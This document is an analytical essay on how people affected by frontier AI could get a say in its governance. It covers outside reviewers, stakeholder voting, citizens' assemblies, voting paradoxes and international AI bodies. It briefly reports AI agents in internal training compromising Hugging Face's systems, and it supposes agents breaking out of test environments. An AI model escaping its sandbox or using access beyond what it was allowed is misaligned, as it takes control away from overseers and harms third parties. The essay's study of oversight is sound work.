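In its published reviews, METR mostly assesses whether Anthropic's reasoning about risk is sound, often against thresholds that Anthropic set. The reviews do not cover whether the people who bear the risk would accept it. Staff at a hospital in Kenya could read that catastrophic risk is low and still not know whether a release would leave the hospital's old computers open to attack.

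This difference hardly matters for the worst dangers. Nobody wants to lose control of a powerful AI system, so a competent reviewer who looks for signs of that protects the hospital as well as the company, even though the hospital had no part in choosing the reviewer. Giving more parties a vote would add little here if they knew less than METR does. Interests diverge over smaller harms, such as when a release earns the developer billions but forces thousands of hospitals to replace software. An expert can estimate both amounts, but technical expertise can't settle whether the hospitals should bear the cost.

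A few changes would bring outside interests into review without giving anyone a veto. Reviewers could be required to tell affected organisations about an incident if the developer doesn't do so promptly. Anthropic notified everyone affected by its four incidents, but Australia did not hear about the Medicare intrusion until weeks after OpenAI learned of it. Outsiders could also be allowed to request a review, as Facebook users can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board. The developer could be required to respond to the reviewer's findings within a fixed time. Foreign governments or hospital associations could choose some of the reviewers, who would then not owe their seats to the developer.

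Public regulators represent more people than a company's own reviewers, but they answer mainly to their own voters. Görgen complains that most of the world is absent from the meetings where companies and the American government decide who has authority over frontier models. The three bills would leave that largely unchanged. Liability under the SAFE AI Act might let some people abroad recover losses caused by an AI agent, if American courts would hear their claims.

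## How can affected people who have no vote be given a say?

A frontier model affects too many people for an institution to hear each of them, so even if the all-affected principle entitles them all to a hearing, some people have to speak for the rest. The institution can reserve seats for organised groups such as trade unions, let anyone who wants to take part do so, or pick ordinary citizens at random.

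### Seats for organised groups

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency that writes treaties on working conditions, gives votes to employers and workers as well as governments. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to a yearly conference. Delegates vote individually, so a workers' delegate can vote against their own government. A new treaty needs two thirds of the votes cast.

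If 100 countries send full delegations and everyone votes, there are 400 votes and a treaty needs 267. The governments have 200, so they can't pass one alone. Governments and workers together have 300, enough to pass a treaty even if every employer votes against it. The 100 employers need 34 other votes to block a treaty.

In June 2026 the ILO conference adopted the first global treaty on gig work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The treaty covers online tasks such as labelling data, which AI developers use for training. Workers who lose pay or access to a platform through an automated decision can request a written explanation and a review that involves a person. Employers' representatives had argued for looser rules, but most of them probably accepted the final text, since there were so few votes against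 it.

Governments were less happy with the procedure. In its closing statement to the conference, *ILC114* (2026), the European Union objected that employers and workers had presented governments with a finished deal. The vote totals help explain the objection, because once employers and workers agree, they have 200 votes in the example and need only 67 of the governments' 200.

The treaty binds only countries that ratify it. The United States voted against it and has often declined to ratify ILO treaties, according to Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers*. Workers' seats let them influence the text, but workers can't make a government ratify it.

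A government might also send a union leader who will do what it wants. The ILO's constitution therefore requires governments to choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with their most representative organisations, and the conference can reject a delegate chosen in any other way by a two-thirds vote. If a country names an employer but no worker, the employer may speak but not vote. These rules don't help groups that have no seat, such as hospital patients.

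The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, includes more kinds of groups. It divides its members into economic, environmental and social chambers, each with a third of the voting power. Under the statutes FSC quotes, a motion needs a simple majority in every chamber and two thirds of the voting power overall.

Suppose 1,000 organisations belong to such a body, 600 of them economic, 250 environmental and 150 social, and all of them vote.

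| Economic members in favour | Environmental members in favour | Social members in favour | Share of all members | Share of weighted vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 33.3% | Fails |
| 600 | 175 | 60 | 83.5% | 70% | Fails in the social chamber |
| 360 | 150 | 90 | 60% | 60% | Fails the two-thirds test |
| 480 | 175 | 90 | 74.5% | 70% | Passes |

The 600 companies could pass anything if each member had one vote and a simple majority decided. Under chamber voting, they also need the support of most of the environmental and social groups, and recruiting another thousand companies would not help them.

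The drawback is that small groups can veto motions. Half the social chamber, 75 organisations out of 1,000, can stop a motion that everyone else supports. FSC also splits each chamber's votes equally between members from the global North and South. If only 15 of the social organisations came from the South, those 15 would hold half the chamber's votes and could block a majority there by themselves.

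A stakeholder council for AI could have separate chambers for developers, workers and public-interest groups, but developers would then have a reason to fund friendly organisations in the other two. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has some defences against this sort of capture. It required the proposer and seconders of each motion to include someone from every chamber (FSC, 2021), and its *Rules of Procedure for the General Assembly 2025* (2025) let a member cast proxy votes for at most five other organisations.

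Critics think industry still gets its way. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* describes an assembly in Bali that voted to allow certification of plantations that had replaced native forest between 1994 and 2020. The pulp and paper lobby had wanted this for years, but the motion won large majorities in all three chambers, and many environmental groups were keener on it than the companies were. Supporters hoped that owners would restore forest and compensate communities in return for certification. Chamber voting can only force the industry to persuade the other chambers, and it did that here. It also let the industry block reforms, because the economic chamber has a veto too.

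### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no formal membership and avoids voting. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and people take part as individuals, even if an employer pays for their time. The chair decides whether the group has reached "rough consensus". Pete Resnick's guide *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that the group must address every objection but need not satisfy every objector.

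Suppose an engineer objects that a new message format will crash older equipment. Under rough consensus, the others have to answer the objection, perhaps by testing the format. If the equipment keeps working, the group can adopt the format even though the engineer still dislikes it. If the equipment crashes, the engineer's objection may block the format even if a hundred others support it. Under ordinary consensus, the engineer could block it without being right. Resnick argues that a hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, while five in favour and a hundred against might be, if none of the hundred has an unanswered objection.

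This suits technical standards because people can often settle an argument by running the code. Participants also share a goal, since their products are worth more if they work together, and those who dislike a standard can usually decline to use it. A company gains little by sending fifty employees to repeat one point, but it can capture a standard less visibly by employing people who have time to write the drafts and answer every email.

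Rough consensus works badly when an objection is about money or values. In 2013 an IETF group had to choose a video format that every browser would support for video calls. Companies were split between one format that involved patent fees and another that was meant to be free, and no test could settle who ought to pay. The group failed to reach rough consensus, and a year later it decided to require browsers to support both.

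AI developers could use rough consensus to agree on a format for incident reports or a test of whether monitoring catches planted violations. Rough consensus is much less suitable for deciding whether to release a model. If translators object that they will lose their jobs because of the release, a developer can answer that consumers will save money, but that doesn't prevent the job losses. The translators also can't opt out of the release the way an engineer can ignore a standard.

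### Citizens picked at random

Random selection reaches people who would never join a union or a mailing list. Organisers of a citizens' assembly typically invite a random sample of the public, balance it by age, sex and region, and pay people for their time. The members hear from experts, discuss the question in small groups and make recommendations. Lobbyists can't know in advance whom to lobby, but whoever chooses the question, the experts and the briefing papers can still bias the result.

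Small samples easily miss small groups. Kenya has about 0.7% of the world's people, so a global assembly of 100 people chosen purely at random would have roughly an even chance of including no Kenyans. Organisers can reserve places by region, but then they have to decide which differences between people justify a guaranteed place.

An assembly's influence depends on what decision-makers do with its advice. Ireland's assembly recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, and voters removed the constitutional ban in a referendum the next year. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised 150 citizens that their climate proposals would go forward "without filter", then rejected some and let others be weakened. AI companies have mostly made weaker promises than Macron's about how they will use the public's advice.

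### What AI companies did with public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that participants proposed principles and voted on one another's through Polis, an online tool for finding where large groups agree. Researchers turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that the model was less biased in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

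Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The version published in January 2026, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), credits Anthropic staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies, objects that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in writing it. Anthropic had shown in 2025 that it could reach many of them. Within a week, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

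OpenAI's 2023 Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten prototypes of ways to consult the public, chosen from nearly 1,000 applications. Landemore advised the programme and says it never grew to match OpenAI's reach.

OpenAI did run a larger experiment of its own, *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of difficult prompts. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules of conduct for its models. People agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed most about political speech, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

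That supports the rules less strongly than it seems to, because OpenAI had picked the prompts, the participants never reviewed the Model Spec itself, and the AI that did the ranking had already learned from data on human preferences. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It had a fair reason to keep some discretion, because people who judge one answer at a time may not consider that a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. But it did not ask the participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

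Meta's forums gave people more chance to talk to one another. In 2022 Meta, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Later forums discussed generative AI, and Stanford's team published *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, April 2024). According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, a recurring result was that people accepted many uses of chatbots as long as companies kept them properly informed.

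More companies took part in November 2025, when 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that Stanford organised with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those uses if, for example, the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. Stanford planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

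No developer in these experiments agreed beforehand to do what the public recommended. Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on individual posts, has more power than any of the forums. Companies asked the public how a chatbot should answer or what an agent should be allowed to do, but none let the public decide whether to train, release or halt a model.

Anthropic and OpenAI both changed some of their rules in response to public input. But a company that can choose which results to adopt will tend to choose the ones that are easiest for it to accept. A developer could say in advance which questions it will let the public decide, and promise to reply publicly, with reasons, on everything else.

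*Living constitutions* (2026) suggests that countries building their own "sovereign" models should repeatedly draft, test and revise the models' constitutions with their citizens. A government has a public mandate that a company lacks, and it could bind itself to the result by law. But the constitution would cover only that government's own model, and nobody abroad would have helped to write it.

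### Can AI help people agree?

The "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is an AI system that drafts statements a divided group can accept. In tests published in 2024 by Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, people in small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted possible group statements, predicted how each person would rank them and presented the one likely to rank highest overall. Participants then criticised that statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. The human mediators were other participants, so the result doesn't show that the system would outperform a professional mediator.

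A statement that everyone accepts may also avoid the hard choice. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in policy discussions between AI agents representing simulated people. In all 1,000 discussions about governing swarms of AI agents, the group agreed at the earliest possible point. Disagreement lasted only when the agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

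In the same project, 746 real people tried three ways of setting a budget for AI safety. They could discuss it themselves with four AI agents, send an agent to speak for them, or give their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness.

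AI agents could let people contribute to far more decisions than they have time for, and could discuss confidential test results that a company would not show to large numbers of people. But in almost 6,000 simulated budget discussions, people got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents based on Claude also had more influence than those based on other models. A person with a better agent, or better advice on how to instruct it, would therefore have a larger say. The organisers could reduce this advantage by giving everyone the same model and the same word limit.

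### When majorities go in circles

Even with equal agents and honest organisers, there may be no "will of the people". Suppose three equally large groups must choose between releasing a model to everyone, releasing it only to vetted organisations, and not releasing it.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Everyone | Vetted only | No release |
| Hospitals | Vetted only | No release | Everyone |
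| Small software firms | No release | Everyone | Vetted only |

The hospitals want to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. The small firms would rather nobody had the model, but most of all they fear that only their bigger rivals will get it.

Customers and small firms prefer a release to everyone to a vetted release. Customers and hospitals prefer a vetted release to none. Hospitals and small firms would rather have no release than a release to everyone. Each option therefore loses to another by two groups to one, and the majorities form a cycle.

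If the groups vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the result. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule can't fully solve the problem. With three or more options, no method of combining everyone's rankings into a group ranking can always respect unanimous preferences, rank two options without regard to how people rank a third, and avoid letting one person dictate the result.

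Majority voting would produce a clear winner instead of a cycle if everyone ranked the options along one scale from strict to permissive and liked each option less the further it was from their favourite. The small firms break this pattern because they like the middle option least. Discussion might help if it revealed that they objected to unfair access, since a vetted release that included small firms could change their ranking.

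Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine preferences, to look for places where the public could influence AI. Different rules suit different decisions, which include whether to build a system for a particular use, which training data to choose, what values the model should have, and whether it has passed its tests.

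One proposal is to set numerical limits using procedures based on the median. If five groups would accept failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%, the median is 3% and the average is 6.2%. If the last group exaggerates and asks for 100%, the average rises to 22.2% but the median stays at 3%. A constitution requires choosing a set of principles. If 60% of people back one list of ten principles and 40% back a different list, choosing the ten most popular principles gives the majority all ten, while a proportional rule would give the minority four.

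Bachmann and colleagues also propose that developers test for token consultation by comparing how the system behaves with and without the public's input. If the affected groups prefer the version without it, something has gone wrong. They warn that equal treatment is not enough, because a system that ignores everyone also treats everyone equally.

The mathematics can't determine who counts as affected, or whether a hospital should count for more than a customer. Bachmann and colleagues suggest settling these questions democratically, for instance through a council advised by experts, although someone would still have to choose the first council.

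### What can citizens judge?

A random group of citizens will know much less about AI than the developer does, so *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes dividing up the work. Citizens are well placed to say how much risk society should accept and for what benefits, and to review afterwards whether an institution acted properly. Working out why an agent broke out of a test is unsuitable for them because it requires specialists, speed and sometimes dangerous information. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had set beforehand.

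This division between values and facts is sensible, but the two don't always separate neatly. An assembly that accepts a one-in-a-million risk still depends on experts to say whether a model meets that limit, and they may be unable to measure the risk. Citizens could instead set rules that someone can check, such as a minimum time for hospitals to repair their software before a model is released.

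Landemore wants the public to judge larger questions, and quickly. Under her plan, AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do. People would then discuss the question with each other online, and local and national assemblies would follow, leading to a global one. The result would not be legally binding, but governments and campaigners could cite it as they do the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

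Landemore admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models summarising their answers have biases. *The Economist* compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That is a good defence of an imperfect draft if the slower stages happen and nobody uses the draft to justify something irreversible before they do.

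*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments. Landemore and Tang think rivals would slow down if each could trust the others to do so, and that evaluators engaged by the companies can't reassure a foreign government. An assembly might be more credible. It would still need specialists to check what was happening inside the data centres, and a government that expected to win the race might not want reassurance.

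### People who are not born yet

An institution can only ask someone else to act for future people, who cannot take part themselves but may live longest with the results. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations. Those bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. In 2015, organisers in the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some groups of residents to discuss local policy as if they were living in 2060. Those groups put more weight on long-term needs than groups speaking for the present.

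An AI council could reserve a seat for such a guardian or ask some of its members to take on the role, but it still wouldn't know what future people want. One guardian might oppose a risky training run because it could cause extinction, while another might support it because it could lead to cures for diseases that would otherwise kill millions of future people. Workers can replace a delegate who represents them badly, but future people can't, so the case for letting a guardian demand reasons or a delay is probably stronger than the case for giving it a deciding vote.

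## How do today's international AI bodies decide?

Several international bodies deal with AI, and most of them can act even if a powerful state objects. Governments accept this mainly because the bodies can impose little on them. The table shows how six of these bodies worked in late 2026.

| Body | Who belongs | What it can decide | Rule | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | What its reports contain | The General Assembly appoints the experts by majority vote | Nobody |
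| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members; companies and civil society also take part | Nothing yet | The two co-chairs write a summary | Nobody |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding states | Its own programmes, observers and working groups | A Council of members decides | States that ratify its founding agreement |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it; most outsiders need an invitation | How to apply and amend the convention | Amendments need every party's acceptance | States that ratify it |
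| Network of AI safety institutes | Government institutes from nine countries and the EU at its founding | Shared methods for testing models | Voluntary agreement | Nobody |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | More than 120 parties to a weapons treaty | New protocols to the treaty | Consensus | States that accept a protocol |

### A UN panel over American objections

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments to promote sustainable development and narrow digital divides, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, a limit that negotiators had already written into the United Nations' draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025).

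The panel's 40 members serve for three years as individuals, so their governments can't instruct them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose the candidates after an open call, and no more than two could share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the whole list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres called the result a "foundational step", while the United States objected strongly.

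The Assembly doesn't count abstentions or absences as votes, so even a two-thirds rule would have required only 80 of the 119 votes cast. Under a consensus rule, the American objection alone would have stopped the appointments.

The United States lost the vote on the panel but gave up very little, because the panel reviews existing research and may not tell governments what to do. The panel can't make a developer hand over test results, and the United States, which voted against it, is the government best placed to make American developers cooperate. METR, a nonprofit with staff inside Anthropic, can see far more of a frontier model than the panel can, though no state voted for it.

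The AI panel does have one advantage over the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments must approve line by line. Governments have no such control over the AI panel's text, so one that dislikes a finding can criticise it but can't remove it.

### A summary that nobody had to approve

The Global Dialogue avoided a vote in its first year. After months of consultations and a two-day meeting in Geneva in July 2026, its co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. Because the text was the co-chairs' own, no government could block it or had to follow it. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the summary identified areas of broad agreement, notably protecting children from AI-related harm.

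The co-chairs of the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, have a harder job, because they are expected to work towards common understandings between governments on the priorities for AI governance. Suppose country A would accept incident reports, outside testing and licences for frontier models, country B would accept only the reports and testing, and country C would accept only the reports. A text that all three must support could include only incident reports. The Center on International Cooperation says that including every country gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get past the lowest common denominator.

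A co-chairs' summary can at least record that A and B wanted more, which a text agreed by all three would probably omit. If the 2027 talks stall, another summary that lists who supported what might be more useful than a vague agreement.

### An AI organisation based in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Twelve of the founders are in Asia and ten are in Africa, and the rest include Russia, Brazil and Serbia (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). No major Western democracy signed (Asia Society, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam signed later, on 31 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

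China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman quoted by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Kazakov (2026) of the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Signing generally commits a state to much less than ratifying does, so fewer than 38 countries had taken on obligations by then.

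*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation of governments that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states. In November, the spokesman stressed practical cooperation with developing countries.

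WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to the summary of the founding agreement in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC does not mention a voting threshold, so the membership list doesn't show how much control China has shared. If each of the 38 members had one vote, 20 could pass a decision by simple majority and 26 by two thirds, while under consensus any member, including China, could block it. Weighted votes could change the balance again.

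China could have a lot of influence even with one vote in 38, because it hosts WAICO's headquarters and makes the models that many members would most like to use. The Asia Society mentions reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models, though the heads of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no pressure to close their models. None of WAICO's listed functions would let the other members overrule such a restriction.

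Even so, a country with no frontier developer may reasonably prefer what WAICO offers to a vote on training runs elsewhere. Computing power, training for engineers and models that work in local languages would help it now. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Guterres attended the signing and told the Shanghai conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO gives its members seats, but the American developers are outside it.

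### Open membership or shared values?

WAICO requires only that a member be a sovereign state, while many Western-led bodies look for members that share their political values. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches across fifteen AI agreements and institutions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. They wrote in June, a month before the signing, so they judged WAICO by its proposed design.

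Guey and colleagues scored each text 0, 0.5 or 1 for how strongly it emphasised each of several principles. They then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted those for human rights and safety. WAICO got +2, the UN panel and Dialogue 0, the Council of Europe convention −1.5 and the EU's AI Act −2. The bodies that screened members by their values also put the most weight on rights and safety. No existing organisation combined membership open to every state with an agenda centred on development, and Guey and colleagues argue that WAICO matters because it fills that gap.

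The index adds three principles and subtracts two, so scores can run from −2 to +3 and zero is not the midpoint. A text that fully emphasised all five would score +1. The index also treats safety as the opposite of sovereignty and development, although a government can want all three. China's action plan for AI lists safety and controllability among its principles. The scores are better evidence of what founders chose to emphasise than of what their organisations will do.

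A second score measured how fully each institution had been set up, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored one out of five in June, compared with three for the UN bodies and four for the Council of Europe convention. The July agreement has filled some of WAICO's gaps.

The convention adopted by the Council of Europe (2024) is an example of screening by values. Its preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share its parties' values. A country that is outside the Council of Europe and did not help write the convention can join only by invitation, which any existing party can veto.

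In return, the parties accept firmer obligations than the UN Dialogue could impose. They must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's duties or deal with the risks in some other way. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties may exempt activities that protect national security. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

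The network of AI safety institutes is another club, but its founding members in November 2024 included Kenya and Singapore as well as the United States, Britain and the EU. China was not among them. The institutes compare methods and run tests together, but they can't order a developer to do anything. Some of them test unreleased models by agreement with the companies, which gives them information that the UN panel lacks. Kenyan officials could learn through the network how to check whether a model threatens hospital software, but they would have no say over the model's release.

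A club can usually agree on more because its members already agreed on much before joining, while an open body can include the countries whose conduct worries the others. For frontier AI, each approach has so far failed to bring in one of the two most important states. Clubs that screen members by their values exclude China, and the United States has not joined WAICO, although its membership is open. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified it.

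### Twelve years of consensus on autonomous weapons

The UN's new AI bodies do not cover military uses, so governments discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. Talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The treaty's parties decide by consensus.

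In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles for autonomous weapons, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. At a review conference in 2021, many countries wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia, India, the United States and others were opposed, so the conference could not agree to start. In 2023 the parties gave an expert group the more modest task of drafting elements of a possible agreement, by consensus and without settling whether it would be binding. The group was to report to the next review conference, in November 2026. At that conference, too, one party's objection was enough to stop the others from opening treaty negotiations.

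The General Assembly has moved more easily because a majority is enough there. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. The resolution led to consultations in New York the following May, which countries outside the weapons convention could also attend. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a further resolution by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States and Russia both voted against it. These resolutions show what most governments want but don't restrict any weapon.

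A majority could also use the Assembly to adopt a treaty, as it did for the arms trade. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Within a week, its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China, a large arms exporter, abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. Of the two largest exporters at the time, Russia has stayed out, and the United States signed but never ratified.

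Governments frustrated with the weapons convention had already negotiated separate bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. The landmine ban still did a great deal of good, because its members destroyed tens of millions of their own mines. A similar treaty on frontier AI would do less good this way, since most of the countries likely to sign it have no frontier models to give up. Security fears can also drive members out. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave the landmine treaty.

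Supporters of consensus reply that it keeps the countries with the most advanced weapons in the talks, and that rules without those countries would not change what happens on the battlefield. The argument is serious, but those countries had been in the talks for more than a decade without accepting a binding rule. Consensus might work better if the majority had a believable plan to negotiate elsewhere after a fixed date. EU ministers usually reach agreement knowing they could vote instead, whereas a government that opposes limits on autonomous weapons loses little by waiting.

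### Procedure first, obligations later

In September 2026, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland led a declaration calling for binding government oversight of frontier models in place of corporate self-regulation. The EU and more than 20 countries, including Singapore, signed it (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly that governments should explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous tests before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested an institution that could do for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear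 technology. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

A framework convention divides a difficult negotiation into stages. States first sign a treaty that sets out a shared aim, creates a regular conference and a secretariat, and defines how members can adopt later agreements, usually called protocols. The first treaty can require something modest, such as yearly reports. Protocols then add specific limits, and each normally binds only the states that ratify it.

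Suppose countries A to E sign a convention that requires each of them to report serious AI incidents. After two years, the reports show that AI agents often break out of their test environments. A, B, C and D adopt a protocol that requires developers to cut off internet access during training. E refuses, so the protocol doesn't bind it, but it still has to report incidents and attends the conference, where the others can keep pressing it. Without the convention, the five might have spent those two years arguing about internet access and ended up with no reports.

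A framework convention on AI could be useful if a serious incident suddenly made governments willing to accept limits. The best precedent is the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on any chemical. Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. Governments already had a treaty and a place to negotiate, and they agreed on limits in the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

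Climate change is the less encouraging precedent. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992, but its Kyoto Protocol came into force only in 2005. Part of the trouble was that the convention left its conference to write its own rules of procedure, and the members have never agreed on the rule for voting. They therefore take nearly all their decisions by consensus. In Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of countries, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, stopped the conference from adopting an accord that most of the others supported. A year later in Cancún, Bolivia objected again, but the chair declared a consensus anyway, so whether objections blocked a decision depended on who was chairing.

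Buchanan and Tullock's theory implies that governments are more likely to accept majority voting before they know which limits the majority will propose. A convention that postpones obligations therefore can't safely postpone the voting rule too.

Governments could also treat signing the convention as a substitute for adopting the protocols. A government can point to its signature and its yearly reports while its companies carry on as before. The convention could reduce this risk by requiring members to vote on a first protocol by a fixed date, though it could not make them ratify that protocol.

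On 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with independent oversight. He also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. His term ends on 31 December, so someone else will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at the Bridgetown summit urged support for an international effort to keep frontier AI under human control. They also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. The summit's Call to Action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Governments often negotiate AI safety and access to computing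 power separately, but the two demands could support each other in a convention. Poorer countries would have more reason to vote for safety rules that came with chips, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund helped to win them over.

### Do these bodies reach frontier developers?

None of the six bodies in the table can stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a Chinese developer from training or releasing a model. A new framework convention would not change this by itself, because a treaty binds companies through the governments that ratify it, and the Trump administration opposes robust regulation.

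WAICO may have a better chance of influencing Chinese developers, because their government founded it. The best downloadable models are Chinese, and people in WAICO's member countries are likely to use them widely. If WAICO's members agreed on a standard for testing such models before release, China could make the standard compulsory at home. That would affect models that the Western clubs have no authority over. But WAICO's announced functions are more about spreading AI than holding it back.

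Countries without frontier developers can also set conditions for selling in their own markets. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks if they offer those models in the EU, wherever the company is based. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. EU governments and the European Parliament passed the law without needing the consent of the US government or US developers. The countries that signed the Norwegian and Finnish declaration could adopt similar conditions together, since avoiding all their markets would cost a developer more than avoiding one.

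Market rules work best on products. They do much less to control models that a company trains and uses only internally, and the agents that compromised Hugging Face's systems were in OpenAI's internal training and tests. The governments that host the laboratories matter most for that kind of danger. Garekar mentions early efforts by the United States and China to set up their own dialogue on AI safety. If that dialogue led to an agreement on training, the agreement would cover nearly every frontier developer, and no other country would have had a vote on it.

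## How would votes work in a joint AI project or treaty?

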